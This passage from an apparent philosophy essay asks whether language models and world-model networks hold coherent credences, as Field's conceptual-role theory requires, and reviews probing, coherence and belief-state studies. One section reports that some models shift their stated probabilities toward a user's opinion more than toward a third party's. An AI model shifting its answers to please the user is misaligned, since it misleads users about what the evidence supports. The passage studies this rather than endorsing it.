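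The Bayes-trained version agreed with the Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases, and the other version did in 69%. This comparison favours the Bayes-trained version because it had learned from the assistant, but two other results are harder to explain as imitation. When the Bayes-trained version disagreed with the assistant, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice. And although neither version had seen the assistant's beliefs about the user, the beliefs that probes recovered from the middle layers were closer to the assistant's in the Bayes-trained version. At the best layer, they diverged from the assistant's final beliefs by 0.35, compared with 0.45 for the other version.

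Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the models' internal states to see whether the models use these beliefs. Inserting a particular prior about the user somewhat altered the Bayes-trained version's recommendations, although no single layer or token carried the effect. Moving beliefs from this version into the other made the second version's recommendations more Bayesian, but still not as Bayesian as the first's. Training had therefore changed both the beliefs and how the model turns them into recommendations.

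These credences are closer than stated probabilities to what Field's theory requires, because they are internal, respond to evidence in roughly the right way and have some influence on action. But they cover only one user's taste in flights. Also, how closely the decoded beliefs matched the assistant's beliefs was not significantly related to how closely the model's choices matched the assistant's choices, so the probes may have recovered only part of what the model acts on.

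## Whether credences survive a change of context

Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded beliefs about one user in one conversation. Field's theory needs a function that still holds in the next conversation, where the text before the question is different. Credences can reasonably differ between some conversations, so we first have to decide which changes of context should leave a credence unchanged.

### Evidence, meaning and irrelevance

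Suppose an operator asks the warehouse model how likely it is that the parcel is at the bay. If a technician has just reported a broken camera, that report is evidence, and the credence should change. If the conversation has moved on to another warehouse, "the bay" refers to a different place, so the question is about a different proposition. If the operator has only switched from formal to casual English, the proposition and the evidence have not changed, so the credence shouldn't either. A change in credence can count against the model having a single credence function only when the change of context is irrelevant in this way.

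What counts as evidence depends on a thinker's other credences. If a network believed that operators write casually only when deliveries have gone well, it would be right to treat casual English as evidence that the parcel is at the bay. To check whether a network is treating the style as evidence, we can see whether its related credences move together. Related credences did not move together when Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their questions about stocks. We can also ask the network how likely casual English is if the parcel is at the bay, and if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, these two credences must differ if the style is evidence for the network.

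Measures of how far context shifts a model's beliefs often don't test whether the evidence justified the shift. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in a model's stated belief or choice of action after it reads more text. The definition separates deliberate persuasion from incidental reading, but a model that responded perfectly to good evidence would also show large shifts.

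### The same questions in separate conversations

The cleanest way to change the context without changing anything relevant is to ask related questions in separate conversations instead of one. Filbry and colleagues did this with 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions, ten for each of three tests. The first test checks whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. The second uses six nested events, such as Russia controlling at least 70%, 75% or 80% of Donbass, and checks that a stricter condition never gets a higher probability. The third checks whether two wordings of the same event get the same probability. A model that fails any of these checks is open to a Dutch book.

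In separate conversations, almost every combination of model and test produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. When the questions were asked in sequence in a single conversation, violations became much rarer for all three models, falling to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B-it. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models know the rules of probability but lack a "persistent common representation" to draw on across conversations.

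The results would look much the same if such a representation existed and the models reported it unreliably. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, however small, and they sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose a model has coherent credences of 0.30 and 0.70 in a claim and its negation. Each report is exact 60% of the time, 0.05 too high 20% of the time and 0.05 too low 20% of the time. The two reports add up to 1 only if both are exact or their errors cancel, which has a probability of

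0.6² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

so 56% of pairs would violate the axiom. In a single dialogue, the model can see its earlier answers and subtract from 1, which it could do with or without a common representation.

Some of the pairs also differ in meaning. One compares courts "blocking" restrictions on postal ballots with courts "striking down" them. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct's answers of 70% for the first and 60% for the second were reasonable, although Filbry and colleagues list this as a violation.

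Small random errors can't explain the whole pattern. The Taiwan answers exceed 1 by 0.23, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct rated Nvidia's shares twice as likely to close below $130 as below $140. These are selected examples, but averaging repeated answers also did little to improve the coherence of Andrews and Sarkar's best model. The readout could still have a consistent bias that depends on the wording, which averaging would not remove. So a representation may be missing, but it is premature to infer that. The experiment does show that coherence within a dialogue is no evidence of coherence between dialogues.

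### Two authors and two styles

Training on text could produce such a bias in a model with no random error at all. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author preprint without external peer review, proves this for a simple collection of texts. Half of them come from an author who always asserts some claim φ, and half from an author who always denies it. There are two styles, c₁ and c₂. The first author uses c₁ with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and the second uses c₂ with the same probability, where ρ is above zero. Given a text in style c₁, the probability that the first author wrote it is

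P(author 1|c₁) = ½(1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [½(1 + ρ)/2 + ½(1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2

A perfect predictor therefore gives φ a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 after text in the first style and (1 − ρ)/2 after text in the second. If ρ is 0.6, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

A bettor can buy a slip on φ for 0.20 euros in one style and sell an identical slip for 0.80 euros in the other. The payouts cancel whether or not φ is true, so the bettor keeps ρ, or 0.60 euros. The theorem gives ρ as the guaranteed profit, but the preprint's definition limits the total stake to 1, and one share on each side adds up to 2. With half a share on each side, the profit is ρ/2, or 0.30 euros. This agrees with the result that arbitrage profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, since the closest single value to 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, which is 0.3 from each. Dragonevskiy's experiments use ρ/2, so the discrepancy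 affects only the theorem.

Style in this collection is evidence about who is writing. As with the old sailor's tale about the Moon, the predictor's two numbers are probabilities of what someone will say, and they conflict only if we read both as credences in φ.

Dragonevskiy accepts that conditioning on style is rational for predicting the texts. It becomes a problem when people use the predictor to answer questions, because they choose their own style and that choice carries no information about φ. More data of the same kind would not help, since the correlation is real and the training objective never compares one claim across two styles. All this seems right, but it is a better argument against this readout than against the existence of a common credence, because a network could represent which author is right and still predict each of them faithfully.

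### Measurements and training across formats

Dragonevskiy also measured how much a bettor could gain from the differences between two question formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The claims were about things like capital cities, the heights of mountains and the contents of imaginary boxes.

| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit between formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
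|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means that the two formats gave probabilities more than 0.5 apart. The first two columns exaggerate the contrast because a median, unlike a mean, hides a minority of large violations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median profit on negations alone was 0.038 in the Russian format and 0.105 in the English one. Its violations were concentrated in a few subjects. Bets on negations and paraphrases made almost no profit on capitals, but their median profit was 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, out of a maximum of 0.5.

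Faults in the readout could also produce large profits, making the model's credences look incoherent when the experimenter was misreading its answers. In an early run, one of the answer letters began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. In a format with numbered options, the answers barely correlated with those in the other formats and flipped after an irrelevant introduction. Dragonevskiy discarded the early run and left the numbered format out of the table's comparison between formats.

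Training can reduce the differences. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions and added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make when its probabilities for a claim and its negation were inconsistent, or when its probabilities differed between the two formats. The mean profit from differences between formats was 0.043, compared with 0.094 after training on the facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that models can avoid the penalty by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with each other but have little to do with the truth.

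A second experiment added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the bettor's mean profit between formats was 0.041 instead of 0.116, and accuracy on new facts was about 85%, slightly higher than without the penalties. With the Brier penalty alone, the profit was 0.137, so the lower profit came from penalising the bettor's gains. Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, improved similarly. One of four runs with Qwen2.5-7B still fell to 51% accuracy, though milder settings avoided this in a small follow-up.

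Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B already assigned probabilities close to 0 or 1 on most items, which might by itself account for its near-zero profit within a format. So coherent answers across contexts are not enough to show that a network has the graded credences from which Field builds conceptual roles.

### User pressure and misleading text

An opinion in the prompt is harder to classify than a change of format, because opinions can be evidence. *BASIL* treats sycophancy as a shift in credence and tries to separate it from a response to evidence. It asks each question with no opinion, with a statement that a named third party expects the outcome, and with a statement that the user does. If an opinion counts only as evidence, the user's should shift the credence about as much as the third party's, so *BASIL* measures sycophancy as any extra shift.

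The shifts are in log-odds. In Llama 3.2 3B, a third party's opinion moved the stated probability slightly in the wrong direction, by −0.079. Attributing the opinion to the user added 0.624, enough to raise a credence of 50% to about 65%. In GPT-4o mini, by contrast, the third party's opinion moved the stated probability by 0.323, and attributing it to the user added only 0.075. In Claude Haiku 4.5, attributing the opinion to the user added 0.069.

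The comparison works only if the user knows no more than the third party, and someone who asks about a negotiation may well have taken part in it. Still, the Llama result looks like a case of irrelevant context changing a credence, because it would be odd for a thinker to find users informative and everyone else slightly misleading. When a model had responded too weakly to the other evidence, the extra shift from agreeing with the user often brought its answer closer to the value that Bayes' theorem required, though for a bad reason.

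In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 samples. The model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

A model can give the same answer 30 times without being certain of it. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, that probability rises to about 0.96 at 0.7, the temperature in the paper's main experiments, and 30 samples will all be right about 28% of the time. A thinker with a credence of 0.9 may reasonably change its mind when several others disagree. In the paper's later tests, the model was markedly more accurate when a single dissenter gave the right answer than when the majority was unanimously wrong, and more authoritative sources reduced its accuracy more. Someone weighing the evidence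 sensibly would respond to dissent and authority in the same direction, though perhaps not to the same extent.

Xu and colleagues also used context that was true but irrelevant. If the right answer was Newton, for example, the other speakers might discuss facts about Leibniz. Those facts give no reason to answer Leibniz, but such context also reduced accuracy, especially when the model had learned few related facts about the right answer.

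In a training experiment, researchers taught Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct 100 new facts and trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Accuracy under pressure averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. They acknowledge that this technique could also make errors harder to correct. A network that ignored all context would have stable credences but could not learn from anything it was told.

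Earlier conversation can change a model's answers even when it isn't intended to pressure the model. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed 8,011 real conversations from 1,396 people before factual questions whose answers should not depend on who asks, and measured the share of probability on "Yes" rather than "No". In some subjects, Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. With so many conversations, small differences become statistically significant, and the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were around 0.1 in log-odds or less. The conversations also differed in topic as well as style, so style may not be the only cause.

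### What changes inside the network

If a change of context affects only the readout, the model's answers should change while its internal representation stays the same. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) concludes that this happens in Llama 3.3 70B. Mentioning the user's identity changed the accuracy of the model's answers, apparently by affecting which answer it expressed, not its representation of the facts.

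Conversations can change more than that. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to general questions. They then gave the model earlier conversations as if it had taken part in them, and applied the probe to both "Yes" and "No" after each question. They subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the factual one, so a negative value means that the probe scores the false answer higher.

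A game of "opposite day" reversed the first probe's scores. In the game, "No" means yes, so the probe may have tracked the expected answer instead of the truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained another probe on examples from both ordinary conversations and the game. This probe's scores still reversed during a conversation about the model's consciousness, but only on questions related to that topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" Its scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same.

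A change of meaning could explain part of this, because "you" may come to refer to a character the model is playing. In a conversation where two language models argued about their own consciousness, the internal scores swung back and forth with the speaker. A science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. These results fit the idea that the model takes on a role with its own answers. They don't show whether the model's credences changed, since the direction the probe reads might have changed its function during the conversation. Either way, a probe trained in one context is not reliable in another.

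### One function, a family or none

The most favourable description for Field is one credence function that takes the context as a condition. As long as the answers within each context are coherent, such a function always exists. Let P_K be the credence function in context K, and choose positive weights w_K that add up to 1. Then define

P(A and K) = w_K × P_K(A)

This P is coherent, and P(A|K) equals P_K(A) in every context. Because we can construct such a P however much the contexts disagree, its existence is no evidence about the network. In Dragonevskiy's example with ρ = 0.6 and equal weights, P implies that people are four times as likely to ask in the first style if φ is true as if it is false. If the network's other answers are inconsistent with that, the interpreter has supplied the connection between the contexts.

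When the network treats context as evidence, its concepts keep the same roles across conversations, because conditionalising never gives synonyms different roles.

Role-play is better described by a family of credence functions, one for each context, with no credences connecting one function to another. A concept then has a role relative to each context. We could define a shared role by requiring two sentences to agree under every function in the family, but they might agree when the model speaks as an assistant and differ when it speaks as a character. The description rules anything out only if one context covers many questions, because if every new prompt may select a new function, any set of answers fits.

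On the remaining description, the network has no standing function and constructs credences as questions arrive. Its weights fix a response to every prompt, but they need not assign one number to each proposition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about Taiwan illustrate the difference. If a dialogue began with the 35% for a blockade, a model that stayed consistent within the dialogue would then give 65% for no blockade. If it began with the 88% for no blockade, the same model would give 12% for a blockade. Both dialogues would be coherent, but the model would have no credence in a blockade until someone chose which question to ask first. Conceptual roles would then exist only among propositions already raised in the same conversation, and could depend on the order of the questions.

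Asking the same questions in several orders within one dialogue would help to decide between the last two descriptions. If the opening context selects a complete function, the order should make no difference beyond noise. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, GPT-4o's credences depended on the order of questions, which favours construction. But Smolin and Wilder could predict a capable model's answers to 16 different prompts from a single hidden number for each case, which would be surprising if the model constructed its credences anew for each prompt.

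The best description of a model's credences may vary with the subject. Answers about capital cities and basic science hardly changed in the experiments that varied format or conversation, so a single credence function fits them well. A family of functions better fits the answers about the model's own nature, and some forecasts may not reflect any settled credence. A network's concepts could then have determinate roles within one subject even if the conditional credences connecting them to another subject changed between conversations.

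## World models that predict states instead of answering questions

Many of the difficulties so far arise because we have to ask a language model questions and interpret its replies. A network that predicts what a camera will show next isn't asked anything, so its probabilities can't depend on how a question is worded. Its design determines what it predicts. Some designs guarantee that the predictions fit one probability distribution, while others produce no probabilities.

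### What each design predicts

Dreamer and MuZero are agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward and also learn a model of their environment. They summarise their observations in a latent state, a list of numbers inside the network. A joint-embedding predictor turns data such as video into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and learns to predict one embedding from another. A masked model learns to fill gaps in a text from the words on both sides.

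| Design | What it predicts | Is the output a normalised probability? | Conditional questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | The next latent state, and from it the observation and reward | Yes, over latent states | What will follow if the agent takes these actions? |
| MuZero | Reward, value and the agent's own choice of action | Yes for those three, but the latent state is a single point | How much reward will these actions bring? |
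| Joint-embedding predictor | The embedding of a missing or future part | No, in the standard version | Which embedding should go with this context? |
| Masked model | The missing tokens | Yes, for each gap | What fills this gap, given the rest of the text? |

Dreamer comes closest to having credences about the future. From a latent state and an action, its network computes a probability distribution over the next latent state, and a decoder turns latent states into images. If the warehouse robot used such a model, an engineer could generate a thousand futures and count how many of the decoded images show the parcel at the bay. All the futures come from one distribution, so the estimated probabilities are coherent, apart from sampling error. But they are probabilities of S, that the camera shows the parcel there. To estimate the probability of G, that the parcel is there, the engineer would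 have to find the parcel's position in the latent state.

Dreamer's model takes actions as inputs and assigns them no probabilities. It can therefore have a credence in G given an action without having a credence that the agent will take that action, as Field's theory allows.

Coherence is less certain when the model infers a cause from an observation. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the camera being broken, 0.8 to a dark image if the camera is broken, and 0.2 to a dark image if it works. After a dark image, Bayes' theorem requires a credence of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, that the camera is broken. Dreamer uses a separate encoder instead of calculating this, and training pushes the encoder towards the Bayesian answer without guaranteeing it. If the encoder gives 0.4, that credence conflicts with the 0.31 implied by the network's other probabilities.

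*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which does not try to predict observations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts. The first turns the observed situation into a latent state, the second computes the next latent state and the reward from an action, and the third predicts the value (the total reward to come) and the action that the agent's search would choose. The model is deterministic, so it has no distribution over next states. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that MuZero represents rewards and values as distributions over categories, but these concern amounts of reward, not whether a parcel is at a bay.

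*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that MuZero's training only requires the next latent state to lead to the right rewards, values and actions. In the warehouse, a real parcel and a photograph of one earn the same reward, so MuZero could give them the same latent state unless they lead to different rewards later. Its model then couldn't distinguish G from S. Training on more varied tasks would limit this, because a model that predicts the right values for more policies and more kinds of value has to match the real environment more closely.

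Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on two control tasks and the video game Breakout. The learned models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate a policy, and their errors grew as the policy differed more from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero's conditional predictions are therefore least reliable when the condition is unfamiliar behaviour.

*MA-JEPA* (2026) describes the standard joint-embedding predictor, whose training loss is a distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. If the loss is the squared distance and a parcel is equally likely to go left or right, the best prediction is the point halfway between the two embeddings. That point would also be the best prediction if the parcel were certain to go to the place it represents, so the output alone does not determine any credence.

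Some newer versions do predict probabilities. *VJEPA* (2026) outputs a single Gaussian distribution instead of a point, and Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, uses a mixture of several Gaussians, so that going left and going right can have separate probabilities. In controlled tests with branching futures, planning with the whole mixture led to substantially better decisions than planning with its average. One would still have to work out which embeddings count as the parcel being at the bay.

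Huang also addresses incoherence between a network's predictions for different distances into the future. Suppose a network gives an open door a 0.9 probability of being open a minute later, and a closed door 0.1. A door that is open now should then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of being open in two minutes, but the network might output 0.75 when it predicts two minutes ahead in one step. This violates the law of total probability, which Potash tested in language models. Huang's training method penalises such disagreements, and in his experiments it made the predictions agree more closely.

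### Conditionals that fit no joint distribution

A masked model can answer conditional questions in every direction, which would seem to make it ideal for Field's theory. But no step in its design makes the answers agree. Suppose a text has two gaps, x and y, and each takes one of two words, labelled 1 and 0. A model might give

P(x=1|y=1) = 0.8 and P(x=1|y=0) = 0.2

P(y=1|x=1) = 0.6 and P(y=1|x=0) = 0.4

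Either line could be true of some joint distribution, but the two together could not. Let p₁₀ be the joint probability that x is 1 and y is 0, and likewise for the other three combinations. The odds on x=1 are p₁₁/p₀₁ when y is 1 and p₁₀/p₀₀ when y is 0. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio

(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₀₁ × p₁₀)

Starting from the odds on y=1 leads to the same expression, so a joint distribution requires the two odds ratios to be equal. Here the odds on x=1 are 4 or 0.25 depending on y, a ratio of 16, while the odds on y=1 are 1.5 or about 0.67 depending on x, a ratio of 2.25. The model's predictions of x therefore imply a much stronger association between the words than its predictions of y do. Taking conditional credences as basic, as Popper does, would not remove the conflict, because his functions obey the same multiplication rule.

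Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting free numbers. Four joint probabilities that add up to 1 have only three. A model that predicts from left to right supplies exactly three, one for x and two for y given x, so the chain rule always makes them coherent. The masked model supplies four, so they can conflict. In general, for a text of L tokens and a vocabulary of V, a joint distribution has V^L − 1 free numbers, and a model that fills one gap at a time supplies L × (V^L − V^(L−1)).

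To measure the conflict, Young and colleagues took passages of web text and found two alternatives for each word in a pair, as in "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". The odds-ratio rule connects eight conditional probabilities for each set, so any seven determine the eighth. Over 7,431 sets, the natural logarithm of the probability calculated from the other seven differed by an average of 0.792 from that of the probability the masked model RoBERTa-large gave, which is a factor of about 2.2. The smaller RoBERTa-base did slightly worse, at 0.836. Young and colleagues acknowledge that how they chose the alternatives was somewhat unprincipled, so the exact figures could change with another method.

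The conflicts also affect answers. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that fills gaps of any length, can answer a multiple-choice question under several masking patterns. For example, a few earlier words of the question can also be masked and then given back to the model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, UL2 gave different answers under two such patterns 14% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probability under any pattern often improved accuracy, so the conflicting conditionals seem to contain different information.

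All these models date from 2019 to 2022, and masked models are no longer the usual design for language. The failure is also not inevitable. *CONTESTS* (2024) describes a case where the conditionals must be compatible because they all come from counts of the same text samples. Incompatibility therefore comes from imperfect learning, unlike the conflict between Dragonevskiy's two styles, which even a perfect predictor of that collection of texts would have.

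The problem can also arise in models that predict from left to right. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), one such network can learn to predict both what an action will cause and which action to take, depending on the order of states and actions in its training data. The chain rule makes its probabilities coherent within each order, but a network that learns several orders gives more conditionals than one joint distribution needs, as a masked model does.

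### Histories that reach the same state

Even if a network's probabilities over sequences are coherent, it may not have a single representation of the situation that a sequence describes. If two taxis reach the same corner of Manhattan by different streets, the same turns are possible for both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test for environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model should allow the same continuations after any two histories that reach the same state. When the histories reach different states, it should reproduce the differences in which continuations are possible.

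A model with no understanding of its task can still pass a test that checks only its next step. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points. One set followed the shortest paths, another the paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third took random turns. They also tested whether a probe could read the current intersection from the network's activations.

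| Training journeys | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations after same state | Distinguishing continuations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The low figures in the last column are partly expected, because the test counts every legal route and the first two models had seen only efficient ones. The figures in the column before it are harder to explain this way, since even the model trained on random walks treated two arrivals at the same state as different half the time. The failures had practical consequences. When the experimenters replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the shortest-path model's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 6%.

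This test resembles Field's definition in comparing two items by everything that could follow from them but, unlike the definition, it ignores degrees. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01. Two histories can therefore pass even if the model gives the same route very different probabilities after each, or fail because one token has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other.

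A more important difference is that the real street map determines which histories should match, while Field's definition has no outside standard. A network that allows different turns after two routes to the same corner misrepresents Manhattan, but its probabilities can still be coherent, and the two histories have different roles for it. The network lacks a single concept of that corner. The probe shows that information about the location is present, but the network's predictions also depend on how the taxi got there.

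Vafa and colleagues found similar failures in language models solving seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it allowed the same further clues after both only 21% of the time. The best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so 53% of the time.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have difficulty keeping track of a changing state. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives a model a description of a small world and a series of events, then tests whether it can work out the resulting state. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole state right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. Every model tested sometimes got the state wrong for one history but right for a longer version of the same history. This can happen because later events overwrite an error, but it also suggests that the models work out each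 answer from scratch instead of updating a stored state.

### Planets and board games

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested how a network learns something new. They gave arbitrary labels to the states of an environment, trained a network further on a few labelled examples, and looked at the labels it then gave to other histories. A network that groups histories by state should give the same label to any two histories that reach the same state.

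Their main example was a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect). When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor. They also searched for a formula to summarise the predicted forces in each of five random samples of solar systems, and found a different one each time. Some of the formulas did not depend on the distance from the sun, whereas in Newton's law force is inversely proportional to the square of that distance.

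Networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves, even if the pieces were in different places. The boards were equivalent for that task. A goal concept could be coarse in the same way. If G and S had always required the same next output in training, a network might treat them as one state.

The evidence is less direct than it looks, because further training changes the network, and Field's theory concerns the roles the network's concepts have before that training. A network can also have a concept without using it to learn a new task from a few examples.

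The failure on planets also depends on design choices. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, that the original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. Even after training, a linear probe could recover positions from these symbols only with an R² of about 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training data to keep errors from accumulating. A network that could see a long history of positions then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, while one that saw only the most recent positions developed a representation of Newtonian force. Two networks can therefore predict the same orbits well even if only one has anything like a concept of force.

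### Beliefs about hidden states

A history often leaves the present state uncertain, so a network that predicts well should track how likely each possible state is. The standard mathematical setting is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits visible symbols. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states after seeing the symbols so far.

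Suppose the warehouse camera is either working or faulty, and keeps its present condition from one minute to the next with a probability of 0.9. A working camera sends a blurred picture 20% of the time, and a faulty one 80% of the time. An observer who gives each condition a credence of 0.5 then sees a blurred picture. The joint probabilities are

working and blurred: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

faulty and blurred: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

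The camera may change condition before the next picture, so these become

working next: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.13

faulty next: 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.37

Dividing both by 0.50, the total probability of a blurred picture, gives a new belief state of 0.26 and 0.74. The probability that the next picture will be blurred is then 0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74 × 0.8, or 0.644.

If two histories lead to the same belief state, every possible future is equally probable after either one. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds that histories with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions. So belief states group histories much as Field's definition groups sentences, and they include the degrees that the Manhattan test left out.

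Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers. They trained one on sequences from a process with three hidden states, calculated the correct belief state for each sequence, and fitted a linear map from the network's activations to those beliefs. The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map reproduced it closely. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

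A network trained to predict the next symbol must represent that symbol's probability, so a probe that seems to find a belief state might be finding only this probability. In the camera example, if b is the credence that the camera is faulty, the next picture is blurred with probability 0.2 + 0.6b, so either number determines the other. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, in which many of the 36 possible belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept information that mattered only for later symbols.

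However, the method cannot show that the decoded probabilities are coherent. The experimenters fit the map to correct belief states, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Because they used least squares with a constant term, the map's outputs add up to 1 for any activations, so this part of the coherence comes from the experimenters' fitting. The evidence about the network is that the decoded values are close to the correct ones on sequences left out of the fitting.

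*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models, which had no special training, read 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden processes, most of them newly invented, and had to infer each process from the letters as they read. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For most combinations of model and process, a readout fitted to the middle layers also predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did.

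They then replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief state at the last ten letters. The models' predictions shifted to those the inserted belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This nearly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. But a belief state also contains the prediction for the next letter, and the models may have been using only that. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

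Success on these processes is weak evidence about a large model's credences in general. The experimenters knew the hidden states and chose processes that the models could predict well. Each process also had only a few hidden states, so the probes tested one small set of credences at a time. A network could track a camera's condition perfectly and still have incompatible credences about the camera, the parcel and the technician. For ordinary text, nobody knows what the hidden states are or what an ideal observer would believe about them.

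*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on documents that were closer to ordinary text but whose content depended on a hidden variable with eight states. The network's activations contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. The text was again built around a single known variable.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B on ordinary web text, without knowing in advance which variables they would represent. Levinson looked for groups of internal features whose activity formed a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as probabilities over three or more states would. In 5 of the 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the model's next token better than any single feature did. Changing the activations further supported only one of these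 five. Levinson reports figures in which all three control groups of randomly chosen features failed the prediction test, but writes in a caption that one passed.

Levinson calls these findings preliminary. The best-supported group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, and most of the others concern grammar or style. If these are credences at all, they are about the text the model is reading, and a network could have them without having any about the world the text describes.

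## Recovering a coherent credence function from incoherent outputs

A defender of Field can reply that only a network's outputs are incoherent, and that a coherent credence function underlies them. That claim could mean that someone can construct such a function from the network's answers, that the network's activations encode one, or that the network uses one to answer questions and make choices. Constructing one takes only simple arithmetic and is possible whatever the network is like inside. Encoding is a fact about the network, but a network could encode credences that have no effect on what it does. Field's theory requires at least that the network encode the function, because narrow role depends on what is inside the system, and on Block's causal reading it also requires that the network use it.

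### The nearest coherent credences

The usual method is projection, which replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set. The result depends on how we measure distance. The model that gave P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.6 has in effect given two estimates of P(A), 0.7 and 0.4. Least squares averages them. We can also average their log-odds, divide each stated probability by the sum of the two, or minimize the total absolute change. The table gives the resulting P(A) for this pair and for a more extreme one.

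| Method | From 0.7 and 0.6 | From 0.99 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.55 | 0.745 |
| Averaging log-odds | 0.555 | 0.909 |
| Rescaling to a total of 1 | 0.538 | 0.664 |
| Least total absolute change | anything from 0.4 to 0.7 | anything from 0.5 to 0.99 |

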